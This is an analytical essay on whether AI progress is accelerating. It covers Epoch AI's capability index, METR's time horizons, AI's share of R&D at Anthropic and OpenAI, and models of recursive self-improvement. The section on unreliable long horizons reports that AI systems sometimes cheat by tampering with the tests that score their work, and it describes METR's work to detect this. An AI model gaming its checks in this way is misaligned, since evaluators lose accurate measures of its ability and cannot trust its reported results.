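A single rise in the growth rate is equally consistent with a one-time change in method and the start of an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require the rate to keep rising after 2024. Epoch AI analyzed data up to 1 September 2026 and found that the highest score among reasoning models had risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

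Splitting the 13 records behind that line at GPT-5 gives a rough check. A line through the six records up to and including GPT-5 rises by about 14 points a year, and a line through the eight from GPT-5 onwards rises by about 17. Individual models scatter by about one point around each line, so the difference between the slopes has a standard error of about two points a year. Chance could easily have produced this difference, though the rate of improvement may also have continued to rise slowly.

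A few months of data can mislead. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 beat it in July. By late August the trend line had reached 165.0, and progress seemed to have slowed. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 167, above the trend value of 165.3. From GPT-5 to Astra, scores rose by about 16 points a year.

Later that month, Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that there were no signs of acceleration, although he expects progress to remain very fast compared with other technologies. His argument is compatible with a break in 2024, since the index has grown at a roughly constant rate in the two years since.

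By contrast, a more recent METR assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that the company's progress had about doubled, according to the website Globaia. Its benchmark trend uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models, so outsiders can't compare it with the public series. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

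The same speed-up in the public record would take months to show. Epoch AI's trend line predicts a record of 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 165.2 to 175.0. If the rate doubled to 28 points a year on 1 September, the expected record would stay within the 90 per cent interval for each date until about February 2027.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit than the ECI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates the time horizon.

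1. **METR times people.** It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. For some tasks METR has to rely on an expert's estimate instead.
2. **METR runs the AI system.** The system gets six independent attempts at each task, with tools and a limit on how much text it may produce.
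3. **METR fits a success curve.** The curve gives the chance of success for each task length, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which it crosses one half.

Suppose a system has a time horizon of two hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success.

| Time the task takes a person | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
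| Chance that the AI succeeds | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The 80 per cent horizon of this system would be only half an hour. METR finds that the two kinds of horizon follow very similar trends, so the choice between them affects the length of the horizon much more than its doubling time.

The 50 per cent chance is an average across tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a person, and the AI is usually several times faster on those it completes.

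### Three doubling times and what moved them

In January 2026 METR replaced part of its task collection and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the new doubling times beside the old ones.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

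A single increase in the growth rate could explain why the doubling times in the last column get shorter from top to bottom, because the periods overlap and all three include the newest models. Suppose a horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, until the end of 2023, and every 89 days in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time up to the end of 2025 would then be 152 days counted from 2019, 110 days counted from 2023 and 89 days counted from 2024, although the rate changed only once. Showing that the rate keeps rising would require separate doubling times for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

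Part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks, which alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. On the new collection, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent, making the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but it considers the new collection better overall.

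The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, also affects its measured horizon. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to one called Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon was 31 times as long as GPT-4o's in Vivaria and 45 times as long in Inspect. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and METR attributes only a small part of the overall change to the new software. Still, if an analyst used Vivaria for the older models and Inspect for the newer ones, the measured differences between them would partly reflect the change in software.

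In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, but this has little effect on the trend. In a two-year series that doubles every 89 days, a 20 per cent error in the last value changes the average doubling time by about four days.

These figures probably reflect a real acceleration. On the new tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, well below the 196 days estimated for the whole period. Epoch AI's break test also found a 40 per cent speed-up in METR's series in October 2024, six months after the break in the ECI.

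*METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives a reason to think the acceleration of 2024 was temporary. Companies have rapidly increased the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training reinforces whatever worked. That share can't keep growing so quickly once it is large, so the essay predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

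### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR can no longer test that prediction well because it has too few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Globaia gives the chart's latest measurement as roughly 17 hours, for April 2026.

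The collection has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. When a system completes nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends mainly on how often it fails the long ones. If only those 31 tasks mattered and each doubling of task length halved the odds of success, completing 24 of them instead of 21 would raise a system's odds from 21:10 to 24:7 and make its horizon about 60 per cent longer. At a doubling time of 89 days, those three extra tasks would lengthen the horizon by more than two months' worth of progress.

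Cheating makes this worse, because a system may trick the automatic scoring into recording a success without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test that checks its work. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several reviewers decide how to score the ones it finds. In the example above, if a system appears to complete 27 long tasks but cheated on six, counting those six as successes rather than failures makes its horizon 3.2 times as long. The effect can be far larger in practice. For one model, METR's estimate is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success.

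At a doubling time of 89 days, the gap between those two figures equals more than a year of progress. A change in the evaluator's rule on cheating could make a chart show a sudden jump or a standstill at the end of the series.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models, also tracks the length of the computer security tasks that AI can complete. Its estimates of the doubling time have become shorter, and recent models are above its trend. This is some evidence that the speed-up is not limited to METR's tasks. But successive estimates would also shrink after a single break in the trend, so they don't establish that progress is continuing to accelerate. A computer can also check success at many security tasks as easily as it can check code, so the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

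### Index points or task hours

The ECI and the time horizon have so far risen together. GPT-4 has an index score of 126.2 and a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 141.8 and an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 has 150.0 and 5 hours 20 minutes. The horizon doubled for about every 3.8 index points between the first two models and every 3.4 points between the last two. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every three months, which is close to METR's own figure. The link is loose, though, since GPT-5 also scores 150.0 but has a horizon of only 3 hours 34 minutes.

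If the relationship between ability and task length changes, the two measures will show different rates of acceleration. For example, if ability rises by 12 points every year but long tasks turn out to need few skills beyond those that shorter ones need, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete will accelerate even though growth in ability does not.

| Year | Index points gained | Points needed to double the horizon | Doublings of the horizon |
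|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Two correct measurements give different trends here. Progress is steady when measured in points, but when it is measured in hours, the doubling time falls from four months to two.

Hours have a true zero and an obvious meaning, but the recorded times for long tasks may be too short. A review of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, points out that people had at most eight hours and that METR averaged only the times of those who persisted and succeeded. An error that affects all tasks by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but one that grows with task length changes it. Suppose one-hour tasks are timed correctly, but tasks recorded at eight hours would take a typical professional 16. A rise in the time horizon from one recorded hour to eight would then be four doublings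 instead of three, and growth that looks steady in recorded hours would be accelerating.

METR also tests contractors who have never seen the project. An employee who knows the code may be much faster, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of that employee's work.

The index covers more kinds of tasks than METR's collection, but its points come from a statistical formula and have no meaning outside it. *General capability* compares it to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. The essay adds that benchmarks depend partly on the models themselves, because designers write new tests around the failures of current systems and companies then train their next systems on similar problems.

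The benchmarks in the index also change. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven more would be added, and each change gives older models new scores. The revisions have been small so far. Between the analyses of late 2025 and September 2026, the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 28.2 to 26.9 points, about 5 per cent.

Arguments about units will not establish which one is correct, but some findings depend less on the unit than others. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, or the reverse, but it cannot create or remove a sharp corner. Evidence for a sudden break in 2024 is therefore more robust than evidence for a gradual rise in the growth rate, provided that the data can distinguish a corner from a curve. They cannot yet quite do so, because there are 17 records and several smooth curves predict almost equally well.

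### A single break or a rate that keeps rising

The two explanations predict different measurements over the next two years.

| Measurement | After a single break in 2024 | If the rate keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| Record on the ECI | About 170 at the start of 2027 and 184 at the start of 2028 | A gain of more than 20 points in 2027, and clearly more in 2028 |
| Time horizon, on new tasks well over 16 hours that people have actually done | Doubling time stays near three months or lengthens | Doubling time falls in each separate year, for example from 90 days to 60 and then 40 |
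| Tests of work that a computer cannot easily check | Little change, or one delayed speed-up | Repeated speed-ups here as well |
| The same models measured in points and in hours | The rate stays level in at least one unit | The rate rises in both units |

For these comparisons, evaluators would have to run old and new models on the same tasks, with the same harness and the same rule on cheating. They would also have to calculate each year's growth rate using only that year's models.

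The ECI has six to eight new records a year, with a scatter of one point around the trend, so its growth rate for a single year has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A rise from 14 to 17 points a year could therefore be chance, but a rise to 20 would be hard to explain that way. The larger rise could still be a second break in the trend, caused by another new training method. A further rise of similar size the following year would be much harder to attribute to a new method, and it could appear in the index by the end of 2028.

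## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems themselves cause the acceleration. Even a further rise in the index's growth rate would not show that this is happening, because companies might have produced the rise by buying more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues collected figures that show roughly how much computing power and better algorithms contribute to AI progress. Each doubling of training compute, the computing power used to train a model, adds about 4.5 points to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds 9 to 10.5 points a year. By one estimate, the efficiency of algorithms triples every year, so a model of a given ability needs only a third of the computing power it needed a year earlier. That adds about 7 points a year. The total, about 17, is close to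 the 14 to 17 points a year that leading models have gained since 2024.

By these figures, computing accounts for more than half of the progress. A company that raised its training compute tenfold in a year would gain 15 points from computing alone, about five more than usual, without any help from AI. The split is rough, because data on training compute since 2024 are scarce and estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year.

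Other inputs to AI development have grown too. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, and the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Isolating AI's own contribution requires examining each step of the feedback loop.

| Link | Possible measures | Where it can break |
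|---|---|---|
| AI does research tasks | Share of code that AI writes, share of work that it leads | AI does only the easy tasks |
| Researchers get more done | Trials, staff surveys, output per person | Other tasks take up the time saved |
| Progress quickens | Efficiency of algorithms, with computing held constant | Experiments, data or long training runs hold it back |
| The quickening grows | Extra research output from each new generation of AI | Improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them |

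### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reports that AI's share of the code merged into the company's shared software rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite this as evidence of rapid automation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* However, a routine test counts as much towards this share as a new training method of the same length, and the share can't rise much further.

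Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. It estimates the share of research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The estimate rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Claude's share rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, but this could happen without its ability accelerating, because a share, like a benchmark score, rises steeply when ability reaches the level that many tasks require. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent in no time, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74) if people did the remaining 74 per cent as before. The true effect could be larger, because Claude probably also helps with tasks it does not lead.

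Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing what to try is a part of research that counts of code don't measure.

OpenAI has published measurements of how much its researchers use AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the steep rise from late July began when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown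 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 per cent or less.

Spending is an input to research, and researchers may get less from the six-hundredth dollar than from the first. But a company that pays for more AI work presumably expects it to be worth the money, so the rise in spending is some evidence that AI has become more useful.

The companies are measuring themselves, and they sell the systems they measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that there is no substitute for such internal evidence, because public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. One example it gives is CORE-Bench, in which a model has to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic is right that this rise is weak evidence of the pace of research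 at a company, but outsiders can't check the internal figures that would be better evidence.

### From faster code to faster research

Suppose a research project takes 30 weeks, of which people spend 10 writing code and 20 choosing questions, waiting for experiments, reviewing code and interpreting results. AI then doubles how fast they write code.

| Coding speed | Weeks of coding | Weeks for the project | Pace of research |
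|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 5 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Eight times as fast | 1.25 | 21.25 | 1.4 |
| Instant | 0 | 20 | 1.5 |

If coding takes a third of research time, then by Amdahl's law, doubling code output makes research 1.2 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic says that the number of lines its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding took a third of their time and they would otherwise have written the same lines themselves, their projects would go 1.4 times as fast. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job.

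Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose that review takes 4 of the 20 weeks not spent coding, and that AI-written code needs twice as much review. If coding is twice as fast, the project then takes 29 weeks, because the extra review uses up nearly all of the time saved.

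The gain in the example also happens only once. Doubling times will keep shrinking only if AI keeps getting faster and takes over more of the other 20 weeks.

Surveys are meant to measure AI's effect on all of a researcher's work. Anthropic staff estimated an uplift of about four times, according to the system card published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Technical workers in METR's survey estimated between 1.4 and 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's 2025 trial gives a reason to agree, since developers in it felt faster when they were slower.

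### A doubling that AI caused

Anthropic tests whether AI is speeding up its own development by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. As of September 2026, it had not found one.

A sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress is a better test than the share of code written by AI, because it concerns progress itself. But it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Requiring the doubling to last is also useful, since one unusually good model can double the apparent pace for a few months.

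METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled, which is the most important evidence since the September result and makes that result look dated. The estimate does not settle the matter by itself, because a company can also double its pace by greatly increasing its computing, and too little time has passed to show that the change will last.

The answer also depends on whether to count AI's effect through revenue. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate, economic loop and consider it obvious that it already operates inside AI companies. It is slower than the research loop because factories and data centres take years to build. A doubling through the economic loop would in a sense be attributable to AI, but not to research done by AI.

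### What outsiders have been able to check

In a shadow evaluation, AI works on a question that human researchers have already answered in unpublished work, and those researchers then judge the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the experiment whose authors recorded their forecasts beforehand, used this method with the questions from two papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the human researchers rejected both of the papers the agents produced. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

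Two cases can't establish a success rate, and people who have spent months on a question may favour their own approach. But they know the problem well enough to notice weak reasoning that a hurried reviewer would miss. Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable case, in which an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though they note that workshop standards can be somewhat laxer than those of the main conference.

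METR tried a narrower task with a clear score, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4 per cent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

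These results fit a wider pattern in which, according to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches fills the first basket quickly but cannot pick the higher apples. Fast early improvements are therefore weak evidence about how long the gains will continue.

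A similar limit applies when AI improves only one part of a system. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing in a training run, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run then needs 55 per cent of the original computing, which makes it about 1.8 times as efficient overall. However much AI improves that one process, the whole run cannot become more than twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

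More systematic checks would need data that companies rarely publish. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose metrics for this purpose. Those that bear on the feedback loop include:

- tests of AI on research tasks, and randomised trials that compare people with AI
- how researchers divide their time, and how much faster they think AI makes them
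- the number of researchers, and how a company divides its computing among different uses
- the capital share, meaning how much of the research budget goes to computing and other capital instead of people.

A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that a company is buying more chips for larger training runs. Automation would be the likelier explanation if researchers were also spending fewer hours on experiments that AI now ran. Outsiders can use public sources to estimate staff numbers and how companies divide their computing. For commercially sensitive figures, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals.

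### How strong the loop has to be

AI can speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts progress as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps build a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. These gains must also continue from one system to the next. Progress can speed up for other reasons, such as more people working in parallel, even while each improvement takes more work.

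Cunningham and colleagues turn the idea into a number. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. It occurs if the product of three quantities is above 1:

- **The return to research**, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They put it at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
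- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** An increase of 1 per cent in the efficiency of algorithms raises the ECI by about 0.065 points.
- **The effect of capability on research**, or how much more research gets done when AI gains one ECI point. This is the least certain of the three.

With these values, the product reaches 1 if each ECI point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

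To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that the older model gave no uplift and that Opus 4.8 gives a fourfold uplift, a figure from a survey of Anthropic's staff. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Repeating the calculation with other values shows how much the result depends on the survey figure.

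| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6% | 0.11 | 9-fold |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6-fold |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8-fold |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 | None |

A feedback loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.56, an improvement of 10 per cent leads to a further 5.6 per cent, then 3.1 per cent and so on, for a total of about 23 per cent. If outside inputs kept growing as before and the strength stayed the same, progress would settle at about 2.3 times its pace without the loop. A strength of 0.5 would double the pace, so Anthropic's test could be met while the loop was still too weak to sustain itself.

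The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the uplift had risen from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, each of the last four would have raised it by 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

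Their paper also estimates the effect in another way, with a less explosive result. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input reflects how much that input contributes. Older studies suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. The effect of a point on research is then 15 to 30 per cent multiplied by AI's share of research spending. To reach the threshold, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budget on running AI researchers. No company has published that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

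An acceleration could also be confined to work that a computer can check, such as making algorithms more efficient. The loop in which AI speeds up its own development would then sustain itself, but economic growth would not necessarily accelerate.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

If AI did all the research, the returns parameter *r* would determine whether progress sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates *r* for several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converts each improvement into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measures effort by the number of tests the developers run on proposed updates.

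For the other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people who published papers. It started from a wide range of plausible values and used that single observation to narrow the range.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software (Epoch AI) | Above 1 in all four | None clearly different from 1 |
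| Three subfields of AI research (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 90% intervals of 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2 |

Chan and colleagues use the estimates in the last row. Two of the three intervals include values below 1. With the average of the central estimates and the initial doubling time of 4.5 months, which Li and colleagues also used, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. (Their sum rounds up to nine doublings and holds the rate fixed during each. The smooth formula gives 15 months.)

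The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research and that nothing else limits it. Labour would hardly be scarce, since Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more computing than today's models. But those researchers would still need computing for experiments, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. These limits matter because Ord found that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

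### Why computing and labour are hard to separate

The estimates of *r* come from years in which companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. If the efficiency of algorithms triples every year while the number of researchers doubles and the computing for experiments triples, the implied value of *r* depends on how much of the research effort one credits to people rather than to computing.

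| Researchers' share of the research effort | Experiments' share | Value of *r* with computing held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.6 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.6 |

The same history is compatible with an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown. More years of the same data would not help distinguish these outcomes, because both inputs would keep growing together. That would require cases in which one input grew and the other did not.

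Chan and colleagues conclude that this confusion biases existing estimates upwards. Some algorithms also give large gains only in large training runs. One example is the transformer, the design behind current language models, which gives relatively small gains in small runs. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might lose much of the benefit of such discoveries.

The averaged estimates may have the same problem. The exponent λ, which measures the immediate effect of extra researchers, is 1.40, although it is usually below 1. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6. The value could be this high because gains from more computing were attributed to researchers.

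Other errors push the estimates down. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they count researchers without accounting for how good they are. Chan and colleagues note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

To separate the effects of labour and computing, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much of each their teams get, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose running the experiment with AI labour instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

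### Where the disagreement lies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out in a note for METR (2026) that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for faster-than-exponential growth. Figures such as the share of merged code written by AI support Amodei's statement in the weakest sense, but they don't establish either of the stronger ones.

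Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their paper is more cautious than the statements about a singularity by the heads of AI companies. They write that the gains from automating AI research have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They think AI could automate most AI research within a few years.

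Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but he thinks the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, that range corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6 times since early 2025, compared with the fourfold uplift Anthropic's staff reported. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

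Cunningham and colleagues also find the loop currently too weak, but by less than a factor of two, and they think it is getting stronger. In the METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

None of these calculations puts the loop above the threshold today. Naam thinks progress is faster than in the past but is not continuing to accelerate, whereas Chan and Cunningham and their colleagues expect each generation of AI to add more to research than the last. A company could test this by measuring how much more research the same teams complete with each new model than with its predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no published evidence on this difference.
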